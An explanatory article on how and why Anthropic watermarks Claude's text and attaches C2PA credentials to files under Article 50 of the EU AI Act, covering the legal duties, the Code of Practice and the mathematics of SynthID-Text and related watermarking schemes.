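# Anthropic's watermarking of Claude output under the EU AI Act

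## What Anthropic announced and when it took effect

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, adds two kinds of machine-readable marks to Claude's output. Text carries a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers cannot see but a detector can measure. Images and some other files carry a signed note in their metadata. Anthropic announced the marks in August 2026, and the first models to use them appeared on 1 September.

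Anthropic watermarks Claude's output to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires suppliers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide, which is a large part of why the measure became a public dispute. Many users feared that the watermark would make Claude's prose worse or reveal their identities. Some people who favour marking complained that hardly anyone outside the company could check for the watermark.

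### From the Code to the first marked text

The EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content came out on 10 June 2026. It describes how a company can meet the marking duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding whether or not a company signs. Anthropic signed in July and is one of around 190 signatories, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, and systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply.

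Anthropic announced the watermarking by updating an article in its help centre, without a product launch. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, took the choice of channel as "a fair signal that this is compliance, not a new feature". Journalists noticed the article on 10 and 11 August. Euronews put the global scope in its headline, *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026).

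Some early reports got the timing wrong. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content*, wrote for TechRepublic that the marking system "took effect August 2". A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, reported for The Next Web that the company had already begun. The legal duty began on 2 August, but Anthropic's explanation, dated 14 August, begins "Future Claude models will generate text that contains a watermark". For older models, the company said only that it was working on them and would add the watermark over the coming months.

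Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the launch of Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, nine days before the cut-off, and no other model until 1 September. On that day the company launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general customers and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same capabilities, for a restricted group of approved organisations. The 1 September entry is also the first to mention the watermark. The law was therefore in force for about a month before Anthropic released a model covered by its promise about new models.

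Claims that watermarking degrades AI writing were already circulating by 24 August, when *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on the AI Act, reported that experts rejected them. As far as Anthropic's notes show, Claude was not yet producing marked text, so the claims could not have been based on it.

Anthropic stressed in its explanation that other large developers had signed the same Code and would introduce their own watermarks. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that OpenAI was then focusing its watermarking on images and audio rather than text. This left Anthropic more exposed in the short run than its explanation suggested.

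### How a mark can sit inside ordinary words

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is one reason Claude words its answers differently when asked the same question twice.

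Many of these draws don matter to the reader. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and…". The word "sugary" has almost no chance of coming next, while "overcast" and "grey" both have a good chance, and the sentence means much the same with either. Normally an arbitrary random number determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret value called the key determines it, together with the few words just before it.

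Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* explains that the key and the recent text together determine which possible next words count as matches, so the matching words change as the text does. "Grey" may be a match in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. A single match doesn't show that text is marked, because unmarked text also contains many matches by chance. Over a long passage, however, marked text contains more matches than chance would produce, and anyone who has the key can count them.

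Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can later work out where they came from. The comparison explains the design well, but only experiments can show whether readers of real text notice a difference.

The method works only where the model has a real choice of tokens, and entropy measures how much choice it has. If the candidate tokens at some step have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Two equally likely tokens give exactly one bit. If one of the two has a probability of 99 per cent, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, which leaves almost no room for a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia",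 where the next word has to be "Mathematica".

Factual prose and computer code contain many steps of this kind, so they carry less of the watermark than a loose description. Even in ordinary prose, the usable places are fairly sparse. Every found eight places in a 55-word sample paragraph where a similar word would likely have worked as well. A detector can therefore provide little evidence about a short text, because a paragraph may offer only a handful of choices to count, and those can match by chance.

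### Metadata in files

Anthropic uses a different technique for files. When Claude produces a file of a supported type, such as a PNG or JPEG image, the company attaches a Content Credential, a cryptographically signed note in the file's metadata that records that Claude made or processed the file. Content Credentials follow an open standard called C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), which camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs also use to record where an image came from.

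A text watermark consists of the words themselves, so it survives copy and paste but weakens as someone edits the text. A Content Credential is stored alongside the content, so taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format is enough to remove it, even if no pixels change.

Content Credentials and text watermarks also differ in who can read them. Any software that supports C2PA can read a Content Credential, and Anthropic offers a free tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, which runs in the browser without uploading the file but does not check text. Detecting a text watermark requires the key, and in early December 2026 Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview, open only to organisations the company approved.

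### A watermark detector and a style detector

Software that claims to detect AI writing, such as Pangram, existed well before Claude had a watermark and is easily confused with a watermark detector. The companies that make it don't have Anthropic's key, so they have to rely on style. Anthropic mentions two of the stylistic signs of AI writing: frequent use of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and a suspicious number of uses of the word "quietly".

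A style detector guesses whether a model wrote a text by how closely the text resembles model writing. It can be tried on text from any model, including everything Claude wrote before it had a watermark, but people who happen to write the way models do risk being falsely accused.

A watermark detector measures how well a text matches one particular key, which gives an estimate of how likely it is that Claude had a part in the writing. If the estimate is low, the text may have come from a person, another company's model, or a Claude model from before the marking began. If it is very high, Claude handled the words at some point but did not necessarily compose the piece. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, whoever wrote the original. Because the detector does not measure style, deleting every "quietly" from an essay would hardly affect the watermark, though it might throw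 off a style detector.

### Which models and products carry the marks

From September, Anthropic marked the output of each new model from launch, and over the autumn it extended marking to older models. It added Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 3 November, with Amazon's Bedrock service due to follow within a week. By 13 November, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the Anthropic help-centre article that had started the press coverage, also listed the text watermark for Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Four older models apparently had only the file credentials then.

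Those four had caught up by 3 December, the day after the transition period ended. That day, the table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* covered nineteen models, nearly all that the company still offered. The table below adds launch dates to that list, most of them from Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps.

| Model | Launched | Text watermark since | Text watermark through cloud partners | Content Credentials in files |
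|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | launch | yes | yes |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | launch | yes | yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | launch | yes | yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | launch | yes | yes |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | launch | yes | yes |
| Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | May to July 2026 | by 13 November 2026 | yes | yes |
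| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | April and June 2026 | 3 November 2026 | yes | yes |
| Sonnet 4.6† | February 2026 | 3 November 2026 | yes | yes |
| Sonnet 4.5†, Haiku 4.5†, Opus 4.5†, Opus 4.6† | September 2025 to February 2026 | between 13 November and 3 December 2026 | yes | yes |
| Opus 3† | 2024 | by 3 December 2026 | no | on Anthropic's own services only |

The dagger marks six models whose text may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes one of three sampling settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the model draws one. The setting top_k limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

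Anthropic gives no reason for the exception. Low entropy is probably part of the reason, because at a temperature close to zero the model almost always picks the most probable token, which leaves little choice to carry the watermark. But this can't fully explain the exception, because the warning covers any non-default value, and a higher temperature gives the model more choice.

The newest models don't have this gap, at least in part because developers can't change the settings. Anthropic tells developers in *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* that a request with a non-default temperature, top_p or top_k returns an error, as it already did with Fable 5. The gap may therefore shrink as Anthropic retires older models. Anthropic had scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for removal on 30 November from its own API, the interface through which developers' programs call Claude, but the model was still in the table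 three days later.

Anthropic applies the text watermark at the model level, so it is present whichever product someone uses. The company names the Claude app, the API, the programming tool Claude Code, Claude Cowork (which carries out longer office tasks) and Claude Tag (which answers requests in the workplace chat service Slack). The watermark is also present when customers use Claude through Anthropic's three cloud partners, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

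Content Credentials apply more narrowly because they require Claude to create a file, which not every platform supports. Anthropic lists its own apps and API as supported, including the versions of its platform on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but not Google's. Marked text carries no visible label, and Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that users cannot turn the marking off.

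## What EU law and the code of practice require

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, Anthropic and other providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a format that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties once they put their systems on the EU market.

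The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest official interpretation of these terms. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines apply only from their formal adoption, which had to wait for the translations. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

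The European Commission treats marking and detection as separate requirements, so a provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the marks does not comply. Whether a method is technically feasible depends partly on its cost, but not on a particular company's resources. Providers do not have to use methods that are still experimental.

Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information clearly, at the latest when they are first exposed to the content, but a reader cannot see a watermark. The Commission therefore treats the detector's result as the information, and counts "first exposure" as the moment when someone who wants to check a text uses the detector. This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of exposure, but an invisible watermark could hardly comply otherwise. It also makes access to the detector more important, since a reader who cannot use it never receives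 the information.

### Output that needs no mark

Article 50(2) does not cover source code. The Commission reasons that marking exists to protect people from deception, whereas code is meant for computers to run. Comments that form part of the code can also be excluded. The law firm William Fry thinks the exclusion probably goes no further, so separate documentation or a prose explanation of the code would still need a mark.

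The European Commission also excludes single words, image captions, interface labels, messages between machines that no human reads, and the intermediate reasoning of AI agents from the marking requirement. Some technical output that stays inside a company needs no mark either, but that exclusion doesn't cover systems offered to the public.

Article 50(2) exempts providers from marking output in three cases. One covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The other two, which matter far more to ordinary users of Claude, apply where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. Under these two exceptions, the Commission counts correcting grammar, light stylistic polishing, changing a format, transcribing a conversation and translating a text as exempt. It does not exempt summarising, nor paraphrasing or rewriting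 that goes beyond minor corrections.

The general test is whether the edit materially changes the meaning, style or intent of the original, which is harder to apply than the list suggests. Translation is exempt even though it replaces every word, presumably because the meaning survives, but a paraphrase in the same language may preserve the meaning just as well. The Commission is also inconsistent about style. Under its general test, a material change of style is enough to require a mark, but its example of rewriting that needs one refers to changes in "style, structure and meaning" together. It is therefore unclear from the guidelines whether a letter needs a mark if someone asks Claude to make it friendlier without altering its content.

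The exceptions apply to each task separately, so a system that both writes essays and corrects spelling has to mark only the essays. The exceptions do not forbid providers from marking exempt text, and Anthropic marks translations even though they are exempt.

### What people who publish AI output must disclose

Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system in their professional work, to disclose deep fakes. These are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The audience must be able to see or hear the disclosure without a special tool, so deployers can't rely on Claude's watermark for this.

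The duty for text applies only to published text, and the European Commission counts a text as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. This excludes private letters and internal company documents. Fantasy novels and most advertising copy are also exempt. The duty does cover an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, as well as investor information in a listed company's report if AI altered the text.

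The deployer doesn't need to label the text if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check or a review by another AI system is not enough. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. Deep fakes have no such exemption, although artistic and satirical works get a lighter rule.

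A newspaper can therefore draft an article with Claude, check it properly and publish it without mentioning AI. The text may still carry a watermark, because Article 50(2) has no exemption for human review and the provider cannot know, when the text is generated, what an editor will later do with it. So a detector could flag the article even though the newspaper has fully met its own duty.

### The transition period, supervision and fines

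Shortly before Article 50 took effect, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. The regulation, best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It gave generative systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply, while systems that reached the market from 2 August onwards had to comply at once.

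The extra four months applied only to the provider's marking and detection duties. From 2 August, deployers had to label deep fakes and any unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest. Nobody has to mark output generated before that date, but a deployer who publishes an older AI text after it may need to label the text.

The Omnibus also clarified who supervises a company like Anthropic. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, such as the Claude app. National authorities supervise most other companies, including ordinary businesses that publish text written with Claude. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities.

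The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies.

### Duties and recommendations in the Code

Six independent experts wrote the EU Code of Practice, and over 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed to the process. These figures come from the European Commission's question-and-answer page on the Code, which has the same title, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Section 1 of the Code is for providers and Section 2 is for deployers.

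The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, gives three words fixed meanings. "Will" introduces a measure that signatories must carry out and that authorities will monitor. "Encouraged" marks a measure as recommended but voluntary. "May" introduces an option, or leaves signatories free to choose how they carry something out.

The European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, which is true in the sense that nobody has to sign it. But several of the Code's "will" measures contain thresholds and deadlines that are not in Article 50, and a company that signs agrees to be judged by them.

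### Which marks go on which output

Under Measure 1.1, signatories will mark most content with two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose two because they found no single technique that meets all four of the Act's quality requirements. A provider may instead use other techniques, or only one, if it can prove to the authorities that its alternative works at least as well.

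The main exception is free-form text, which means plain characters without a file around them, such as an answer in a chat window. Such text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories will watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, even though the drafters accept that the watermark may be less reliable at that length than in a very long text. The drafters consider text below 200 tokens too short to watermark with even basic reliability, and expect this threshold to fall as methods improve.

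| Output | Marks a signatory has to apply |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and, unless the text is very short, a watermark |
| Free-form text longer than 200 tokens | A watermark |
| Free-form text shorter than 200 tokens | None |
| Source code | None (outside Article 50(2)) |
| Translations and grammar corrections | None (exempt under Article 50(2)) |

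The 200-token rule leaves a gap between the Code and the law. A 150-token chatbot answer is much longer than the captions and single words that the Commission excludes from Article 50(2), but a signatory can send it without any mark under the Code.

Providers may also log what their systems produce or store fingerprints, which are condensed descriptions used to find a piece of content again. They cannot rely on either method alone. A provider that chooses logging will log only the output and let users control what it keeps and for how long. Bontcheva and colleagues add that this option does not create a general commitment to record prompts.

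Under Measure 1.2, signatories will, where technically feasible, preserve metadata marks on material that users enter into their systems, and their terms or documentation will prohibit people from deliberately removing these marks. The required prohibition covers only metadata, so the Code does not oblige Anthropic to forbid users from rewording a text until the watermark fades. However, signatories will not sell or promote tools designed to circumvent metadata marks or watermarks.

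Two other marking measures are optional. The code encourages signatories to record details such as the provider's name and the time of generation, and to give users a way to add a visible label.

### Who gets to use the detector

Measure 2.1 requires signatories to provide a way to detect every type of mark they use. Detection will be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations will always have free, unlimited access.

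The general public will normally also get access to the detector if they may come across the content. Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for watermarks in free-form text, where weak or misleading results are more likely. A provider may restrict access to detectors for these watermarks, but it will still have to admit verified experts with a legitimate need, including those same journalists, researchers and civil society organisations. The restriction is supposed to end once more reliable methods become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date for that. Anthropic's private preview depends on this exception.

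The Code's exception does not fit easily with the guidelines. In the guidelines' passage on detection, the European Commission requires providers to make the means of detection available to people who may encounter the content, and it does not mention restricted access for free-form text. But the Commission has judged the Code adequate, so the supervisor will probably accept a signatory restricting its text detector as the Code allows, though a court could disagree.

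The Code also protects people who submit text for checking. Signatories will process the text only to look for marks or to meet narrow needs such as security, and will delete it immediately afterwards. The Commission adds in its guidelines that marking and detection should not involve information about who created the content.

Measure 2.3 requires detection results to be understandable to ordinary people and, where feasible, to indicate whether they are based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Measure 2.2 allows providers to add forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, similar to the style detectors. It is optional because the drafters did not consider such methods mature enough to satisfy the Act.

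### How well the marks have to work

Measures 3.1 to 3.4 cover, in order, the four qualities that Article 50(2) requires of technical solutions. A solution is effective if people can obtain the detection results and understand them, and the Code sets no numerical threshold for this. Reliability concerns unaltered content. Signatories will measure how often their detector makes mistakes on texts of different lengths and kinds, including texts that do not carry their mark.

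Robustness concerns how well marking works after someone changes the content. For text, the listed changes include swapping words, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. Signatories will also assess deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it to misrepresent where content came from.

Interoperability means that different companies' detectors work together. No common standard for watermarks existed when the Code came out, so signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one solution. They can use a common method for sending a query to the right company's detector, add a public signpost to the content to show which detector to use, or join a shared detector. They can also use another solution if it achieves something comparable.

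None of these measures sets a minimum accuracy. The code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues calls for a "high level of reliability", but only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. A text watermark that paraphrasing destroys could therefore still comply if no established method does better. Quality is also assessed across all of a provider's marking techniques together. That helps with images, where metadata and a watermark can make up for each other's weaknesses, but not with free-form text, where the provider has to rely on the watermark alone.

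Under Measure 4.2, signatories will test their marks and detectors before launching a system and regularly afterwards, in conditions that resemble real use. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they will use their own, along with industry best practice. They can choose to bring in independent experts. The remaining measures under this heading require them to document how they comply, train the relevant staff and give the authorities access on a reasoned request. No measure requires them to publish their detectors' error rates.

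### What a signature proves, and who signed

Signing the Code commits a company to its measures but does not show that the company has carried them out. Bontcheva and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Signing still has legal value, because the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may treat a company's actions under it as a mitigating factor when they set a fine.

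A company that signs a section of the Code must accept all the commitments in it. Signatories can withdraw later but then lose the benefits of signing, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies, may have to compare its measures with the Code's point by point, and can expect more requests for information.

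Roughly 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November, 266 had signed, but only 103 of them had signed Section 1, which covers marking and detection. Amazon, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed that section.

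## How Claude's text watermark and file credentials work

The Code requires Anthropic to watermark long passages of plain text but lets the company choose the method. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and deployed in the Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues published the algorithm in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024). Anthropic has not published its settings, so results for Claude may differ from those in Google DeepMind's experiments.

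SynthID-Text does not alter the model and comes in only when the software draws the next token.

### From the key to the g-values

Before each draw, the software puts the secret key and the last few tokens through a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Dathathri and colleagues used the last four tokens, so the number for position t, called the seed, is

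s_t = h(x_{t−4}, x_{t−3}, x_{t−2}, x_{t−1}, k)

where the x's are tokens and k is the key. The software then hashes the seed together with each candidate token, which gives the candidate a score called a g-value. In the simplest version, the g-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. "Grey" might get a 1 after "today was cold and" but a 0 after some other four words.

These calculations use only the key and the text, so a detector that has the key can recompute every g-value without needing the user's prompt or running the model. Not needing the prompt matters because people who copy an answer from Claude seldom copy the question with it.

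### The tournament

SynthID-Text picks the next token by running a knockout tournament. It samples the competitors from the model's probabilities, with repeats, so a token with a probability of 0.6 fills about 60 per cent of the places. It pairs them at random, and the token with the higher g-value in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The winners compete in further rounds, called layers, each with a new set of g-values, until one token remains.

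Each layer halves the field, so a tournament with m layers starts with 2^m competitors. Three layers need only eight. Google DeepMind generally used 30, which would mean more than a billion draws for every token, but the software can calculate the outcome without making the draws. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one layer. If a token w has probability p(w) before the layer and g-value g(w), its probability afterwards is

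p′(w) = p(w) × [1 + g(w) − r], with r = Σ p(v) g(v)

Here r is the total probability of the tokens whose g-value is 1. The formula makes those tokens more likely and tokens with a g-value of 0 less likely. If all the candidates have the same g-value, their probabilities don't change. The software applies the formula once per layer and then draws a single token from the resulting distribution.

The formula multiplies the model's own probabilities, so a token with zero probability stays at zero. Rare words also stay rare on average. Anthropic's example is "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast" that Claude would almost never use with or without the watermark.

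### A worked example

Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" a probability of 0.4. The tournament has one layer, so there are two draws and one match. The two words can have four combinations of g-values, all equally likely.

| g-value of "overcast" | g-value of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins | Average g-value of the winner |
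|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 0.64 |
| Average | | **60%** | **0.62** |

When the g-values are equal, the winner is picked at random from two ordinary draws, so "overcast" is still chosen 60 per cent of the time. When only "overcast" has a g-value of 1, it is chosen unless both draws are "grey", which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time. When only "grey" has a 1, "overcast" is chosen only if both draws are "overcast", which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time.

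Over the four cases, "overcast" still wins 60 per cent of the time. But the winning word has an average g-value of 0.62, whereas a word chosen without the key would average 0.5. Someone without the key can't calculate the g-values and sees only a normal mixture of "overcast" and "grey".

The size of the signal depends on how often the two draws produce different words. If they produce the same word, the match changes nothing and the winner's g-value averages 0.5. If they differ, at least one of them has a 1 in three cases out of four, so the winner averages 0.75. Writing C for the probability that the draws agree, which is the sum of the squared token probabilities, the winner's average g-value is

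1/2 + (1 − C)/4

In the example, C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, which again gives an average of 0.62. When the next word is certain, as with "Mathematica" after "Principia", the draws always agree, so C is 1, the average is exactly 0.5, and the word adds nothing to the watermark. A word with a probability of 99 per cent adds almost nothing, because the average is only about 0.505.

Extra layers bring diminishing returns. Each one gives the detector another g-value to count for the same word, but also uses up some of the available choice. In the example, the first layer's g-values make "overcast" or "grey" more likely, which leaves less choice for the second layer, and the average g-value falls from 0.62 in the first layer to about 0.606 in the second. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem from the supplement to the *Nature*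 paper that, with two competitors, a layer always raises the expected value of C unless the model was already certain.

### How the detector scores a text

The simplest detector averages all the g-values in a text. For a text of T tokens and a tournament of m layers,

Score = (1 / mT) × Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, s_t)

where g_ℓ is the g-value for layer ℓ. Unmarked text should score close to 0.5 and marked text somewhat higher. The detector compares the score with a threshold, because unmarked text can score above 0.5 by luck.

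Chance affects the score less as the text gets longer. If a text consisted entirely of choices like "overcast" or "grey", with a single tournament layer, its expected score of 0.62 would be 2.4 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text after 100 choices. After 400 choices it would be 4.8 standard deviations above, which almost never happens by chance. Real text gives a weaker signal per layer because many of its tokens are nearly certain, but a tournament with 30 layers makes up for some of that.

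Dathathri and colleagues also tested better scoring methods. One gives more weight to the early layers, which contain more of the signal. Another is a Bayesian score, trained on examples of marked and unmarked text, that estimates the probability that a new text is marked. Detectors can also allow for unclear evidence. Google's released detector labels text "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain".

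### Repeated phrases

The same four tokens and the same key always give the same g-values. If an article used the phrase "the Court of Justice" a dozen times, the watermark would favour the same next words each time. Earlier research found that this repeated bias can damage a text, for instance by sending the model into a loop.

SynthID-Text avoids this with repeated-context masking. While the model writes a response, the software keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used for the watermark. If a context comes up again, the software draws the next token normally, without a tournament. Only the first of the twelve uses of "the Court of Justice" can therefore affect the watermarking of the word after it.

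In most of Google DeepMind's experiments, the list covered only the current response. A provider could extend it to earlier responses, which would leave more text unmarked and require more storage.

A provider also has to decide whether the user's prompt goes on the list. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that the public reference code starts each response with an empty list, but a one-line change would fill it from the prompt. With that change, the corrections Claude makes to a user's document would usually be unmarked, because a corrected word tends to follow several words copied from the original, and that context would already be on the list.

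### What "non-distortionary" promises

Anthropic says that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. Researchers call a watermark with this property non-distortionary, but Dathathri and colleagues found that earlier papers had used the term for several different things. They separate three levels:

- For a single token, the probabilities stay the same when averaged over all possible seeds. A tournament with exactly two competitors in each match guarantees this.
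- For a single response, the probability of the whole text stays the same on average. This also requires masking within the response.
- For several responses, the probability of the whole set stays the same. This requires the software to remember contexts from one response to the next.

Google DeepMind chose the middle level for its main tests and for Gemini. At this level, any single response is as good a sample of the model's writing as an unmarked one. There is therefore no mathematical reason to expect a noticeable difference in a single answer, though quality tests are needed to check whether people notice one in practice.

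The guarantee does not cover someone who asks the same question many times. If Claude reaches "today was cold and" again under the same key, the g-values will be the same. With one layer, "overcast" might then have an 84 per cent chance in every answer. With 30 layers the choice is close to fixed, and the one-layer formula implies that two fresh answers would agree on the word at least 89 per cent of the time, averaged over keys, compared with 52 per cent without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen setting somewhat reduces the variety between responses. This matters more to a user who wants ten different openings for a story than to one who wants a single email, though the effect shrinks as soon as the preceding words differ.

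SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, in which more than two tokens compete in each match. With three draws in the weather example, "overcast" wins 93.6 per cent of the time when only it has a 1, and 21.6 per cent when only "grey" does. The average g-value rises from 0.62 to 0.68, which makes the watermark easier to detect. But over the four cases "overcast" wins 58.8 per cent of the time, down from 60 per cent with two draws. With two draws, a word gains exactly as much from a favourable g-value as it loses from an unfavourable one, but with three the gain and loss are no longer equal.

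### Aaronson's proposal

Anthropic traces the approach to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who worked on watermarking during a leave at OpenAI. He described the idea publicly in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. OpenAI's software would choose each token with a pseudorandom function, which produces numbers that look random to anyone without the key. If several tokens were equally likely, the software would take the one to which the function assigned the highest number.

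Tokens usually have unequal probabilities, and Aaronson explained the rule for that case in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). The key and the recent text give each token i a number r_i between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token a probability of p_i, the software picks the token with the largest value of

r_i^(1/p_i)

For an unlikely token, 1/p_i is large. Raising a number below 1 to a large power makes it very small, so the token wins only if its r_i is extremely close to 1. The exponents ensure that each token wins with exactly its original probability. In the weather example, "overcast" still wins 60 per cent of the time, but the winner's number averages about 0.66 instead of 0.5. A detector checks for this excess. *MirrorMark* (2026) explains that the recomputed numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text and skew towards 1 in marked text.

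Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, written after Anthropic's announcement, calls SynthID "based on" his scheme, which is a fair description of the principle. Google DeepMind also kept the step that derives the seed from the key and the recent tokens, which both Aaronson and Kirchenbauer's group had used. The tournament, however, is a new way of choosing the token. Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the context fully determine the token, while a tournament leaves some of the choice to chance. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text balanced detectability and variety better than Aaronson's method and was easier to detect in text of the same length, especially when the model had little choice of token.

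OpenAI built a working prototype but never deployed it. Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor without a watermark. Researchers have continued to improve the scheme. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) presents a simple new detector and proves that, under certain assumptions, the detector is close to the best possible.

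### Green lists, which change the probabilities

Another well-known method does alter the model's probabilities. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) used the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the strict version, the model may never use a red token. This makes the watermark very easy to detect but can spoil a text. For example, if "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model can't complete the name.

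The softer version adds a fixed amount δ to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies the green tokens' probabilities by e^δ, after which the software scales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. If G is the total probability of the green tokens before the change, the new probabilities are

- e^δ p(w) / [1 + (e^δ − 1)G] for a green token
- p(w) / [1 + (e^δ − 1)G] for a red token

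The detector counts green tokens. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, unmarked text of T tokens should have about γT of them, and the test statistic is

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. Unmarked text would contain about nine green tokens, but the marked text had 28. The probability of that happening by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

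A drawback of this method is that it changes the average probability of each word. In the weather example, suppose half the vocabulary is green and δ = 2, one of the settings that Kirchenbauer and colleagues analysed. "Overcast" then has a probability of about 92 per cent if it is green and "grey" is not, and 17 per cent if the reverse is true. If both words have the same colour, it keeps its 60 per cent. The average over the four cases is 57 per cent, so the less likely word gains, whereas the changes cancel out in a two-competitor tournament.

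A near-certain word is fairly safe under the softer rule, but it does become slightly less likely. Suppose the right word has a probability of 99 per cent and many other tokens share the remaining 1 per cent. At the same setting, those other tokens would together come up about 2.3 per cent of the time, averaged over lists, which is more than twice the probability the model assigned them. A two-competitor tournament would leave the average at 1 per cent.

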